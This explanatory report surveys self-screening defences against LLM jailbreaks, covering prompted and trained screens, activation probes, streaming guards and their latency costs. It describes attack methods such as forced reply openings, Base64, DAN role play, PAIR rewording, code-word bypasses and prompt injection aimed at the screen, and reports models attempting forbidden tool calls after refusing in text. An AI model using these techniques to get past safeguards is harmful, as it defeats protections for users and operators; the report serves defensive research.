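# What self-screening jailbreak defences still need for real-world deployment

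## What is a self-screening defence, and what did its designers leave to be done?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting one token (a word fragment) at a time. The companies that offer these models train them to refuse dangerous requests, such as a request for instructions for making a weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model comply anyway. A self-screening defence adds a second check before the user receives an answer. The same model, a related model, or a small classifier that reads the model's internal state judges whether the request or the answer is harmful. This judge is called the screen, and the model it protects is called the target model.

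Researchers proposed self-screening defences in 2023 and early 2024, using models that are now several generations old, and left a short list of unsolved problems. Defences derived from them now protect Google's Gemini (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026) and Anthropic's Claude (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026).

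### Why a model trained to refuse still answers

In the classic account, *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) traced jailbreaks to two weaknesses in safety training. One is competing objectives. A model learns to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. For example, a user might tell the model to begin its reply with "Absolutely! Here's". The instruction looks harmless, but a reply that begins this way is very unlikely to continue with a refusal. Wei and colleagues tested this on 32 harmful prompts from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming (authorised attempts to defeat a safeguard in order to find its faults). GPT-4 answered 3% of them when asked plainly, 22% with a forced opening of this kind, and 6% when the forced opening was only "Hello!".

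The other weakness is mismatched generalisation, in which general training gives a model far more abilities than its safety training covers. GPT-4 could read Base64, a way of encoding text as a string of letters and digits, but had probably seen few Base64 requests that it was supposed to refuse. Combining several such tricks raised the attack success rate against GPT-4 to 94%. An attacker who could try all 28 attacks in the study succeeded on all 32 prompts against both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3.

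Qi and Panda (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that forced openings work so well because safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. An attacker who controls those tokens bypasses most of the training's effect.

More recent work has looked at activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, averaged the activations for 300 harmful prompts and for 300 harmless ones and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction, and the further a new prompt's activations point along it, the more strongly the model registers harm. Taking the same difference a few tokens later, just before the reply begins, gives a direction for refusal. In the layers where the two come apart, one can be active without the other, and different jailbreaks exploit this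 differently:

- A role-play attack called DAN left the harm signal in place and suppressed refusal.
- PAIR, in which another model keeps rewording the request, suppressed the harm signal. The refusal signal actually rose, and the attack still worked.
- CodeAttack, which hides the request inside program code, suppressed both, so that the prompt looked much like a harmless one.

The harm signal came back once the model had started writing its answer, strongly for DAN and PAIR and more weakly for CodeAttack. The detailed measurements come from two fairly small open models, though Chua and colleagues found the same separation in five model families.

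So refusal is a separate mechanism from recognition, and apparently a fragile one. According to *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), refusal in many models depends on a single internal feature, and all six jailbreaks examined there weakened that feature in most cases. In *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, Chen, Liu and Cao (2026) give a theoretical reason to doubt that better training could simply fix this. They define "refusal-escape directions" as small changes to an input that move the model from refusing towards answering while it still represents the request as harmful. To remove them all, the parts of the network that produce ordinary helpful answers would also have to cancel these effects, which creates a trade-off between safety and usefulness. The result rests on assumptions about how neatly a model represents harmful meaning, so it does not prove that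 robust refusal is impossible. Kramár and colleagues take the practical view that current training is not robust enough and that something else has to monitor the traffic.

### What a second judgement adds

With a screen in place, an attack has to beat two things. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak defences, define success accordingly: the screen must allow the exchange and the target model must still produce harmful content. In terms of probabilities,

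P(harmful answer reaches the user) = P(target answers) × P(screen misses it, given that the target answers).

If 30% of attacks succeed against the target model and the screen misses a tenth of those, 3% get through. The screen's value depends mostly on how often it misses attacks that have already fooled the target model. If the screen is a copy of that model, the same disguise may well fool it too. If it misses nine in ten of those attacks, 27% of all attacks get through, compared with 30% without the screen.

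There is some reason to expect better, because the screen only labels the request, while the target model carries it out. An order to begin with "Absolutely!" should have less effect when the only reply expected is a yes or a no. But the change of task can also make screening worse. *PARDEN, Can You Repeat That?* reports that simply prompting a model to classify toxic content had "limited efficacy", and suggests that this is because safety training teaches a model to say "Sorry, I can't do that", which is a different skill from sorting text into categories. PARDEN instead asks the model to repeat its own output, so that its trained habit of refusing serves as the screen.

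### Who judges, and what is there to judge?

The simplest judge is the target model itself, run a second time with a prompt such as "is this harmful?". This needs no training and remains a standard option. NVIDIA's *self check* documentation, for example, describes a setting that prompts a language model to decide whether to let a user's message through. Another option is a separate, usually smaller model trained for the job. A third is a probe, a very small classifier trained on the target model's activations. The target model computes these activations anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation, but only someone with access to the model's internals can build one.

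Any of these can check the request, the answer or both. Checking the request can stop an attack before the model has written anything, but the check has to detect harmful requests however attackers disguise them. Checking the answer examines the text that would do the damage, but has to wait for the model to produce it. Either check can fail on its own. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who got past a check on requests by scattering fragments of a harmful question through program code, and others who got past a check on answers by having the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". Their remedy is an exchange classifier, a screen that judges the answer together with the request that produced it, so that code words in the answer can be read alongside the request that set them up.

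Strictly, a self-screening defence is one in which a model checks itself. This report also includes defences that use trained relatives of the target model or probes, because designers moved beyond the strict version almost immediately. *SelfDefend* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the full account of one of the two founding proposals, allows the screen to be a copy of the target model but recommends a dedicated, cheaper model in practice. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) accordingly lists SelfDefend among defences that use a separate language model. Anthropic's screens are likewise smaller Claude models, fine-tuned to guard larger ones. Some cases fit the category less clearly, since *SelfDefend* also uses a tuned Llama 2 to protect GPT-4, an unrelated model. This report includes that version because it grew out of the original self-screening proposal.

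### The first version: checking answers

The earlier founding proposal is *LLM Self Defense* (Phute, Helbling and colleagues, 2023). Its method is very simple. The target model writes its answer, the system pastes it into a fixed prompt asking whether the text contains harmful content, and another instance of a language model replies yes or no. Phute and colleagues tried it with GPT-3.5 and the small open model Llama 2 7B, collecting 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from each.

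A screen can raise a false alarm by flagging something harmless, or miss something harmful. When Llama 2 judged its own answers and the question came before the text, it missed 2 of the 50 harmful answers and raised false alarms on 21 of the 50 harmless ones (42%). It even flagged a reply about how to open a spreadsheet. Putting the question after the text cut the false alarm rate to 9% and the misses to one. On answers written by GPT-3.5, Llama 2 still flagged 38% of the harmless ones with the question placed last. When GPT-3.5 was the screen, it raised no false alarms.

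The wording of the prompt was the only control available, because this kind of screen returns a bare yes or no. Most trained screens and probes return a score instead, and the operator chooses a threshold, the score above which the screen flags a message. Suppose a probe scores four requests between 0 and 1:

| Request | Score |
|---|---|
| A cake recipe | 0.02 |
| A disguised request for a nerve agent | 0.40 |
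| A pharmacy student's question about lethal doses | 0.55 |
| An undisguised request for a nerve agent | 0.97 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the probe wrongly flags the student's question and misses the disguised request. Raising the threshold to 0.6 lets the student's question through but still misses the disguised request, while lowering it to 0.3 catches the disguised request but still blocks the student. No threshold gets both right because the probe scores the student's question higher than the disguised request, and only a better probe would change that.

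Phute and colleagues concluded that their method cut the success of attacks to "virtually 0". They based this on only 100 harmful answers, which is thin evidence, especially as they hand-picked the Llama 2 ones for being explicitly harmful. They also did not test the defence against the best-known automated attack of the time, which appends a computed string of characters to the request, because they could not get the attack to work. *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (2024) makes the same criticism about thin testing and reports broader experiments in which models identified attacked requests and answers with high accuracy. It also notes that the self-evaluation step can itself be attacked.

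### The second version: checking requests in parallel

The screen in *LLM Self Defense* cannot start until the model has written an answer. In February 2024, Daoyuan Wu and colleagues proposed a way round this, the original SelfDefend, in a vision paper, which sketches a research programme and offers some early evidence. SelfDefend sends each request to two copies of the model at once. One copy answers as usual, but the system holds its text back. The other is told to point out any part of the request that breaks the safety rules, or else to reply "No". If it replies "No", the system releases the answer. Otherwise, the system blocks the answer and can tell the user which part of the request was the problem. Because "No" is so short, the check should usually add no delay that an ordinary user would notice.

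The argument for this defence is that every jailbreak must eventually contain the harmful request, and existing models can recognise such a request when asked to look for it. This is plausible for a forced opening or a role-play script, but seems less so when an attacker spreads the request over several innocent-looking messages, none of which contains it.

Wu and colleagues had very little evidence for the idea. They tested it by hand on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with one example of each type of attack. A screen that caught only half of all role-play jailbreaks would still pass a single role-play test half the time. Such tests can show that the mechanism is possible, but they cannot give a miss rate, and they do not support the vision paper's claim to defend against all existing jailbreaks. Measurements came later, in the full SelfDefend paper, which covered ten kinds of attack.

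### What Wu and colleagues left to be done

The designers set out three directions for research. The most pressing was a screening model that is cheap, fast and robust, since running a second copy of GPT-4 on every message roughly doubles the bill. But a cheap, fast screen is hard to make robust. Wei and colleagues had already argued that a safeguard must be as sophisticated as the model it guards, because a screen that cannot decode Base64 cannot flag a Base64 request. GPT-4 could decode it, but GPT-3.5 mostly could not. A small screen can therefore miss disguised requests that only a large model can interpret. One possible solution is to use probes, which draw on the target model's own processing of the text. Another is a cascade, in which a cheap screen checks everything and passes doubtful cases to a more expensive one.

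Wu and colleagues also wanted to train the target model on caught attacks, so that it would learn to refuse them without the screen. The useful cases would be those that the screen flagged but the target model would have complied with. However, the screen can only supply attacks it already catches, and training against known attacks has had mixed results. Claude v1.3 had apparently learned to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried on it failed. But it also refused a harmless request in the same role-play format, and other kinds of attack still worked.

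The remaining direction was to reduce computation by caching verdicts or skipping some checks. Most traffic is harmless and much of it is repetitive, so the reduction could be large. But an adaptive attacker, someone who knows or learns how the screen behaves and changes the attack accordingly, could exploit a rule for skipping checks. For example, if requests that resemble approved ones go through unchecked, the attacker can try to make a harmful request look like one of them.

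Wu and colleagues acknowledged one gap, attacks carried only by images or sound, and the full SelfDefend paper also left these out of scope. A screen that reads only the text of a request cannot detect a harmful instruction in a picture when the text merely asks the model to follow it. Such attacks are no longer unusual, and *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (Mao, Cui and colleagues, 2025) surveys jailbreaks that use manipulated images, audio, or combinations of media. A check on the answer should be less affected, because the harmful output is usually still text. A probe might also detect these attacks, since the target model has to process the picture before it can act on it, but a probe trained only on written requests may not recognise them.

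## Can a model recognise a harmful request that it would otherwise answer?

A model can usually recognise a harmful request that it would otherwise answer, provided that the request is still somewhere in the text. Self-screening relies on the same model classifying a request as harmful when an operator asks for a verdict, even though it may comply when a user asks for an answer. Experiments since 2024 have mostly confirmed this difference, but they have also found that recognition can fail, especially when an attack rewords the request or leaves the model to infer it.

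### The same prompts, judged and answered

*Why Not Act on What You Know?* (Ding, Kuang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a defence called SAGE, tests this most directly. It uses 500 prompts produced by ReNeLLM, an attack that rewords a harmful request and nests it in an ordinary task such as filling in a table. Five open models first judged whether the prompts were harmful and then, in a separate step, simply answered them. A GPT model graded the answers. The last column follows from the paper's prompt-by-prompt breakdown.

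| Model | Prompts judged harmful | Prompts answered safely | Share of unsafely answered prompts that the same model also misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 53% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92% | 35% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84% | 8% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 21% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99% | 37% | 0.3% |

The last column matters most for a defence, because it gives the screen's miss rate on attacks that have already succeeded against the target model. Blocking every prompt that the model itself judged harmful would have cut Qwen2.5 7B's rate of unsafe answers from 92% to about 14%, but Llama 3.1 8B's only from 47% to 21%. The larger Llama was much better than the smaller one at judging these prompts but worse at refusing them, so recognition and refusal need not improve together.

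Qwen2.5 72B's perfect score means little without a false alarm rate, because all 500 prompts were harmful and a judge that flagged everything would also have scored 100%.

A related gap appears in newer models that can call outside programs, known as tools. *Mind the GAP* (2026) found that models sometimes refuse a request in text but attempt the forbidden tool call anyway. When the operator's instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 did this in 79.3% of the cases where it had refused in text. Instructions that stressed safety lowered the rate to between 1.0% for Claude and 31.3% for DeepSeek. Refusing a request is not quite the same as judging it harmful, but the result suggests that what a model writes about a request is not a reliable guide to what it will do.

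### Why the verdict and the answer differ

Ding and colleagues looked for the cause in three of the smaller models. They deleted the tokens of a jailbreak prompt one at a time, measured how much each deletion changed the output, and kept the 15 most influential tokens. For Qwen and Gemma, those tokens covered 16% of the original harmful request when the models were answering and 33% when they were judging. In one example, words such as "create" and "summarize" had the most influence on the answer, while "stealing" and "hacking" had more influence on the verdict.

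Jailbreaks also moved the activations for harmful requests towards those for harmless requests, and adding an instruction to judge the request moved them back. So the operator's instruction seems to change how the model processes a request as well as how it responds.

A model can also recognise harm only after it has started to answer. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) describes models that write harmful content and then append a safety disclaimer. It suggests that once an answer has begun, the pressure to continue it fluently outweighs the signal that something is wrong. This fits Chua and colleagues' finding that the harm signal returns during the answer.

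*Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (Liu, He and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) measured how much of a model's internal signal that a prompt is harmful survives when the prompt is disguised. The researchers trained a small probe on each layer's activations at the last token of the prompt, in seven open Llama and Qwen models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They then disguised harmful prompts, for example with a role-play frame or a statement that the content was fictional. Disguises that changed the apparent meaning cut refusals by 41% but reduced the performance of probes in the middle layers by only 6%. In the final layers, activations for the disguised prompts moved sharply away from the pattern that normally precedes a refusal. Liu and colleagues conclude that these jailbreaks succeed because the model does not act on the signal, even though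 it is present.

That conclusion needs qualifying because, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, a probe can pick up a feature that merely correlates with harm. They trained their probes on 1,000 prompts derived from explicit images and 1,000 harmless descriptions of scenes at home. Such a probe might partly be detecting sexual content, or anything that does not resemble a home scene. On Llama 3.1 8B, it flagged 91% of a separate set of jailbreak prompts, which is encouraging, but this set appears to have contained no harmless prompts that would show whether the probe flags anything unlike a home scene.

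The other qualification is that the disguises mostly wrapped a harmful prompt in extra text and left its original wording in place. PAIR rewrites the request, and Chua and colleagues found that this weakened the harm signal. The two results are compatible if wrapping a request mainly defeats enforcement while rewording it also damages recognition.

Song, Xie and Yin (2026) argue in *AISA* that models acquire an internal signal of harmfulness before safety training. They examined versions of Llama 3.1 8B that other developers had tuned to comply with every request, including one trained on forbidden material. Simple classifiers trained on these versions' activations still separated harmful from harmless requests, and relied on directions similar to those in the standard model. If this holds generally, such a classifier could protect a model that has almost stopped refusing.

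### Asking for a verdict, or training for one

The full SelfDefend evaluation, from June 2024, is now mainly of historical interest, but it compared prompted screens with trained ones on the same kinds of attack.

Wang and colleagues began with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using each as both target and screen. They tried two instructions. The direct instruction, much like the one in the vision paper, was to give the harmful part of the request, or answer "No" if there was none. The intent instruction was to summarise what the user really wanted and then judge the summary, and it included two worked examples for the screen to follow.

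The ten attacks included DAN role play, computed strings of characters and prompts written by another model. DrAttack split a request into harmless-looking pieces, Puzzler gave the model clues from which to work out the request, and another test translated requests into Bengali. A set of 805 everyday instructions represented normal traffic.

Wang and colleagues then trained a cheaper screen by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. They took the opening messages from 38,961 conversations in an Anthropic red-teaming dataset, recorded GPT-4's verdict on each message under both instructions, and used these verdicts to tune two copies of Llama 2 7B. The table averages results across the ten attacks with equal weight and counts every attack the screen missed, even if the target model would have refused it. The GPT-3.5 screens were tested on attacks prepared for GPT-3.5,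 and the others on attacks prepared for GPT-4. Llama Guard 3 is a safety classifier from Meta.

| Screen | Attacks missed | Everyday requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, direct instruction | 88% | 2.3% |
| GPT-3.5, intent instruction | 32% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4, direct instruction | 7% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4, intent instruction | 15% | 0.5% |
| Tuned Llama 2 7B, direct | 24% | 3.1% |
| Tuned Llama 2 7B, intent | 18% | 0.5% |
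| Llama Guard 3 | 27% | 1.4% |

With the direct instruction, GPT-3.5 was worse at recognising harmful requests than at refusing them, contrary to the premise of self-screening. It complied with 26% of the DAN prompts when answering, but missed 98% of them when judging whether they were harmful. The intent instruction cut the miss rate to 1.5%, so the model could recognise these prompts when given a suitable instruction.

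The tuned models beat prompted GPT-3.5 despite their small size. Wang and colleagues describe them as matching GPT-4. This is true of the intent version when the target model's own refusals are also counted, with about 9% of attacks getting through whether the screen was the tuned model or GPT-4. It is not true of the direct version, where 11% got through with the tuned screen and 5% with GPT-4. The tuned direct screen, which had learned only from English examples, missed 71% of DrAttack prompts and 72% of Bengali prompts. The main comparison also doesn't include an untuned Llama 2 as a screen, so it is hard to tell how much of the performance came from the training.

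Newer work suggests that a very small trained component can do about as well as a prompted commercial model. Song and colleagues attached a simple classifier to each attention head, a unit that combines information from different parts of the text. They ranked the heads on validation data, kept the best 16, and averaged their scores just before the model began its reply. Across 13 datasets, this probe averaged 91.9% accuracy on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 92.0% for GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from August 2025, used as a detector.

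Five of those datasets resembled the probe's training data, which might have raised its score. On the other eight, the probe averages 93.1% and GPT-5-mini 94.0%, so most of the result holds. Song and colleagues attribute about half of their success to the training examples. Their set of roughly 14,000 prompts gave better results than an established set of 33,000, both for their own detector and for competing ones.

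The advantage of probes over prompting is less clear in the USENIX study. Prompted models judged prompts with an average accuracy of 65–82%, while a probe combining several layers of the same models reached 91–94%. But three of the four test sets consisted largely of prompts for generating explicit or violent images, which were similar to the probe's training data. On the fourth set, which mixed tweets with harmful instructions, the probe scored 84.3% on Llama 3.1 8B against 82.7% for prompting, and prompting did better than the probe on Qwen3 4B. Some of the disagreement on image prompts may also reflect different ideas of what counts as harmful.

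### Making the target act on its own verdict

SAGE uses a long instruction to make the target model judge each request itself, without a separate screen. The model must look for harmful content and for harmful tasks hidden inside innocent ones, refuse if it finds any, and otherwise answer. Ding and colleagues tested SAGE on Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B against seven attacks, including PAIR, ReNeLLM, CodeAttack and DeepInception, which hides a request in nested fictional scenes. Average attack success fell from 57–74% to 1–5%. The older method of Phute and colleagues, which checks the finished answer, left it at 7–29%.

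The SAGE paper also reports good results on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but against only two attacks. Its main measure counted an attack as successful if the reply lacked a stock refusal phrase, and SAGE instructs the model to refuse with one of those phrases. A separate grading of how harmful the answers were supports the result, so the improvement is probably real.

Removing either half of the instruction weakened the defence considerably. Without the order to refuse, attack success on Gemma rose from 0% to 87% across ReNeLLM and CodeAttack by the phrase-counting measure. This figure is an imperfect guide to harm, because the CodeAttack replies in that test were almost harmless on average, even though most contained no refusal. Still, asking a model to analyse a request does not guarantee that it will act on the analysis.

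This dependence on the target becomes a serious problem when the target has little safety training. Song and colleagues compared several defences on a version of Mistral 7B with its refusals trained away. They scored its responses to a standard set of harmful requests from 1 (a refusal or useless answer) to 5 (full compliance). The undefended model scored 3.47. SAGE lowered the score only to 2.75, while SelfDefend lowered it to 1.07 and AISA to 1.01. SAGE relies on the target to decide whether to refuse, and this target had been trained to comply. SelfDefend makes that decision outside the target, and AISA uses the probe's score to push the target's next words towards a refusal.

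*Look Before You Leap* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate model to list the risks in a request and gives this list to the target model as guidance. This reduced attack success by 34.17% on average, but here too the target model has to act on the warning.

The wording of the instruction can matter a lot. *SAID* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has the target model extract the separate intentions behind a request, place a short phrase before each one, and submit them as new requests. If the model refuses any of them, the system refuses the whole request. Like PARDEN, it screens requests using the model's existing tendency to refuse. Against six attacks, it cut Vicuna 7B's average harmfulness score from 4.34 to 1.05 on a five-point scale.

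Recognition depended heavily on the phrase, however. Another model, Guanaco, correctly rejected 95.3% of harmful requests when the opening was "Can I", but only 39.8% with a longer opening that began "Could you explain". SAGE looked much less sensitive to wording, as two rewordings of its instruction performed about as well as the original. But those rewordings kept the same structure and explicit order to refuse, so they were a milder test. An operator who changes the model or the prompt should probably measure recognition again.

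### When the screen shares the target's blind spots

A screen derived from the target model may miss the same disguised requests that the target misses, because the two were trained on much the same text and represent requests in similar ways.

In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 was much more likely to miss a harmful prompt as a screen if it also answered that prompt as the target. Of 100 PAIR prompts, the target answered 33, and the copy screening with the direct instruction missed 11. If the two kinds of failure were unrelated, about four prompts would have fooled both, but ten did. The screen therefore missed 11% of all the prompts but 30% of those the target answered. TAP, a branching version of PAIR, gave nearly the same pattern.

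Harmless rewordings could explain part of this. PAIR and TAP keep rewording a request until the target stops refusing, and some rewordings may have removed the harm along with the warning signs. Wang and colleagues counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, so they would have included such cases. Even so, the pattern is what one would expect if PAIR weakens the harm signal that both copies use.

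The SAGE data are mixed on whether models are more likely to misjudge the prompts they answer unsafely. Llama 3.1 8B misjudged 44% of the prompts it answered unsafely and 24% of those it answered safely. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 12% and 2%. Qwen2.5 7B showed the opposite pattern, with 15% and 29%, but it had answered only 38 prompts safely. Whether a model misjudges the same prompts it answers unsafely therefore seems to depend on the model and the attack.

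A screen from a different model family, or a probe alongside a separate classifier, might help if their mistakes differ. Combining layers within one model may also help, since in the USENIX study early layers of Qwen3 4B detected prompts with a fictional framing that the final layers mostly missed. The missing experiment would compare screening by a copy of the target with screening by an unrelated model of similar ability, on attacks that have already fooled the target and that human reviewers still consider harmful.

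### Instructions aimed at the screen

A prompted screen is also vulnerable to prompt injection, because it reads the attacker's text. The model receives the operator's question and the user's request as one stream of tokens, and nothing in that stream reliably separates instructions from material to judge. An attacker can therefore write to the screen directly, for instance by claiming that the request has already passed a safety review and that the correct verdict is "No".

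SelfDefend's intent instruction puts a marker line before and after the request, but an attacker who knows the format can type the closing line early and add text that appears to come from the operator. SAGE may be more exposed, since a single pass both judges the request and answers it. SAID judges extracted intentions instead of the original wording, which should remove some of the attacker's instructions, but the model that extracts the intentions still has to read the full text.

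In the vision paper, Wu and colleagues proposed using prefix tuning to replace the written detection instruction with a sequence of numbers, which is learned from labelled examples and placed ahead of the input. The model's own weights stay unchanged. The operator would not have to search for the right wording, and an attacker could not imitate an instruction that has no words. Prefix tuning might also make the instruction harder to override, but the model would still process the attacker's text after the prefix, so that text could still influence the verdict.

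The full SelfDefend paper kept the written instructions and tuned the screen with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Wang and colleagues report that the tuned models resisted prompt injection. Other researchers have used learned prefixes to make the answering model itself safer, and SAID selects its phrase from 16 written candidates. None of this work establishes whether a learned prefix makes a screen harder to manipulate. A useful test would compare a written instruction, a learned prefix and LoRA tuning on the same model, attacking each with text designed to dictate the verdict.

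Probes avoid the simplest form of the problem because they don't follow instructions, so an attacker can't just tell them what verdict to give. The attacker can still look for text that changes the activations a probe reads, but this is usually harder.

### Telling a recognition failure from an enforcement failure

These results suggest a way to test whether a defence fails at recognition or enforcement. A tester would collect attacks that succeed against the unprotected target and get three verdicts on each, one from the target acting as a judge, one from a probe on its activations, and one from a stronger model or a human expert. If the target or the probe flags the attack, enforcement failed, and a system that blocks on that signal would have stopped it. If both miss an attack that the stronger model or expert judges harmful, recognition failed. The test also needs harmless requests in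 the same disguises, with every threshold set to the same false alarm rate. Otherwise, a judge that flags anything unusual will appear to recognise harm.

The SAGE experiment comes close to this design but lacks the harmless requests. If its results are taken at face value, almost all of Gemma's unsafe answers, and a little over half of Llama 3.1 8B's, were enforcement failures, in which the model recognised the request as harmful but answered anyway. Adding a screen addresses these failures because the system no longer depends on the target to act on what it recognises. Any attack that still gets through a working screen is a recognition failure, so recognition becomes the bottleneck.

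Deciding what is harmful may now be a bigger difficulty than recognising disguised requests. AISA's probe on Llama 3.1 8B was 99% accurate and GPT-5-mini was 93% accurate on a dataset that mixed nine kinds of jailbreak with ordinary instructions. They were 79% and 76% accurate on a dataset that mixed forbidden questions with harmless ones that sound dangerous, even though the probe had been trained on examples of the same kind.

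## How can every message be checked without making users wait?

A service can hide most of the delay by running the screen while the target model prepares its answer. This works well when the screen only has to output a short verdict on the request, but less well when it reasons at length before deciding or has to check an answer that the target has not finished writing.

Chat services usually stream their answers, showing each word as the model produces it, so the delay that users notice most is the wait for the first word. A check in series runs before the target starts and adds its whole duration to that wait. A check in parallel starts at the same time as the target, and the system holds back the answer until the verdict arrives. If S is the time the screen takes and T is the time the target takes to produce its first word, the added delay is:

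- in series: S
- in parallel: max(0, S − T)

Suppose the target model needs 400 milliseconds to produce its first word. A reasoning screen writes out an analysis before giving its verdict.

| Screen | Time to verdict | Delay added in series | Delay added in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short verdict | 250 ms | 250 ms | none |
| Reasoning screen | 3 s | 3 s | 2.6 s |

Running the screen in parallel with the target saves at most T, so it helps little when the screen is slow. But the same three-second screen would add no delay if the target reasoned for ten seconds before showing any text.

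Parallel checking wastes some computation because the target starts work on requests that the system then blocks. If the target can use tools, the system has to hold back its tool calls as well as its text, since it cannot undo actions such as sending an email.

A check on the finished answer can't start until the target model has written the whole answer, so the user has to wait for both. Suppose, for illustration, that the answer takes eight seconds to write and one second to check. The first word then appears after nine seconds instead of 0.4. *SafeBehavior* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) accepts some extra delay because certain jailbreaks hide their purpose too well for a check on the request alone. The defence summarises the intent behind the request and stops if it is harmful. Otherwise the model writes an answer, reviews it, and rewrites it if the review is inconclusive. In this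 example, adding a two-second intent check and an eight-second rewrite would increase the wait from nine seconds to 19.

### SelfDefend's checkpoint

SelfDefend is the best-known parallel design. As soon as its screen outputs "No", the system releases the text that the target has generated so far and streams the rest. With the direct instruction, "No" is the screen's first output for a harmless request, so the release starts almost immediately. The intent instruction is slower because the screen must first summarise the request.

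Wang and colleagues measured the delays in 2024, on models that are now old. With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as screens, over 95% of everyday requests had no added delay in three of the four combinations of model and instruction. In the fourth, GPT-3.5 with the intent instruction, about 80% had no added delay and the average delay was 0.072 seconds. The tuned Llama 2 screens added an average of roughly zero seconds with the direct instruction and 0.008 seconds with the intent instruction. Jailbreak prompts took longer. The highest average delay for any one attack was 1.56 seconds with GPT-4 as the screen and 0.39 seconds with the tuned models.

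These figures probably understate the delay a chat user would notice. Wang and colleagues subtracted the target's own time from the total time, and they seem to have measured the target's time to its last word instead of its first. They suggest that GPT-4's delays were longer on jailbreaks because its refusals were short, which makes sense only if they timed the complete answer. Suppose the target produces its first word after 0.4 seconds and its last after 3 seconds, and the screen takes 1.5 seconds. The added delay is zero when measured at the end of the answer, but the user sees the first word 1.1 seconds late.

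The same study compared the delay added by SelfDefend and other defences, averaged over ten attacks and the everyday requests. The tuned SelfDefend screens added 0.03 and 0.08 seconds, while Llama Guard 3 added 0.29. Much of this gap comes from when the screens run rather than from the models themselves. SelfDefend runs in parallel with the target, but the target had to wait for Llama Guard to finish before it could start. An operator could run Llama Guard in parallel too, and its 0.29 seconds would then add no delay to a target that needs 0.4 seconds.

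### Checking while the answer is being written

Checking the request while the model writes its answer leaves the answer itself unchecked. At 50 tokens a second, a 600-token answer takes 12 seconds to write. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predict, Don't React* that if a screen needs the complete text, the operator must either keep the user waiting or show unchecked text. A streaming screen avoids this by giving a new verdict as each piece of text arrives.

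The operator still has to decide what to do with text that the target has written but the screen has not yet cleared. The operator can hold back a small buffer. At 50 tokens a second, a 32-token buffer delays the first word by 0.64 seconds and adds no further delay as long as the screen keeps up. Alternatively, the operator can show text immediately and retract the answer if the screen flags it. This adds no delay, but the user may already have read or copied the text, and a program receiving the answer may already have acted on it. Retraction seems acceptable for an insult, but much less so for weapon instructions, where a single sentence could do most of the harm.

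Judging a partial answer is hard because the same opening can lead to a harmless ending or a harmful one. Before a screen can learn to do this, someone has to decide how to label each fragment. If every fragment of a harmful answer is labelled harmful, a harmful answer that begins with "The" teaches the screen that "The" is dangerous. If a fragment is labelled harmful only once the harm is explicit, the screen may pass "To build a bomb, first you must", since no instruction has appeared yet.

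Qwen3Guard-Stream, which Alibaba's Qwen team built on its Qwen3 models, tries to find the point at which an answer becomes unsafe. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the developers located this point in each training example by cutting the answer off after each token, having several models continue it, and looking for cuts where at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial. Because some models drift into harmful text however the answer begins, another model then judged only the text before the cut. The developers labelled the first token that met both tests, and everything after it, as harmful.

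Small error rates add up when a screen checks one answer hundreds of times. If it wrongly flags one harmless token in 10,000, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 6% of harmless 600-token answers. Qwen3Guard-Stream therefore acts only when it flags two tokens in a row. This should prevent many false alarms, though probably fewer than if errors were independent, because neighbouring tokens share nearly all their context.

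The streaming version, which checks fragments, scored about two points lower on F1 (a 100-point score that combines misses and false alarms) than the version that reads complete answers, but it never has to reread earlier text. The developers also simulated streaming with the complete-answer version by resubmitting the whole answer so far after every 32 new tokens. For a 640-token answer, this requires processing 6,720 tokens in 20 checks, more than ten times the length of the answer, and the ratio grows as answers get longer.

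Kavumba and colleagues instead built StreamGuard, which predicts how harmful the rest of the answer is likely to be. For each fragment in the training data, they generated 16 continuations using four models, had a safety classifier score each one between 0 and 1, and used the average as the training target. If 12 of the 16 score 1 and the rest score 0, the fragment gets 0.75, even if it contains nothing harmful yet. A variant used the highest score instead of the average.

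They tested the screens on 813 harmful answers where human annotators had marked the first unsafe sentence. A flag was on time if it came before the end of that sentence. The last column is from a separate set of harmless answers that share vocabulary with harmful ones.

| Screen (8 billion parameters) | On time | Late | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, strict setting | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
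| StreamGuard, average score | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| StreamGuard, highest score | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |

Prediction seems to help catch harm a little earlier. Training on the worst continuation catches it earlier still, but flags about 50% more harmless answers. However, the unsafe sentence came first in 91% of the examples, so the test provides little evidence about long answers that turn harmful near the end. An "on time" flag may also come at the last word of the unsafe sentence, so to keep that sentence from the user, the system would need to hold back about a sentence of text.

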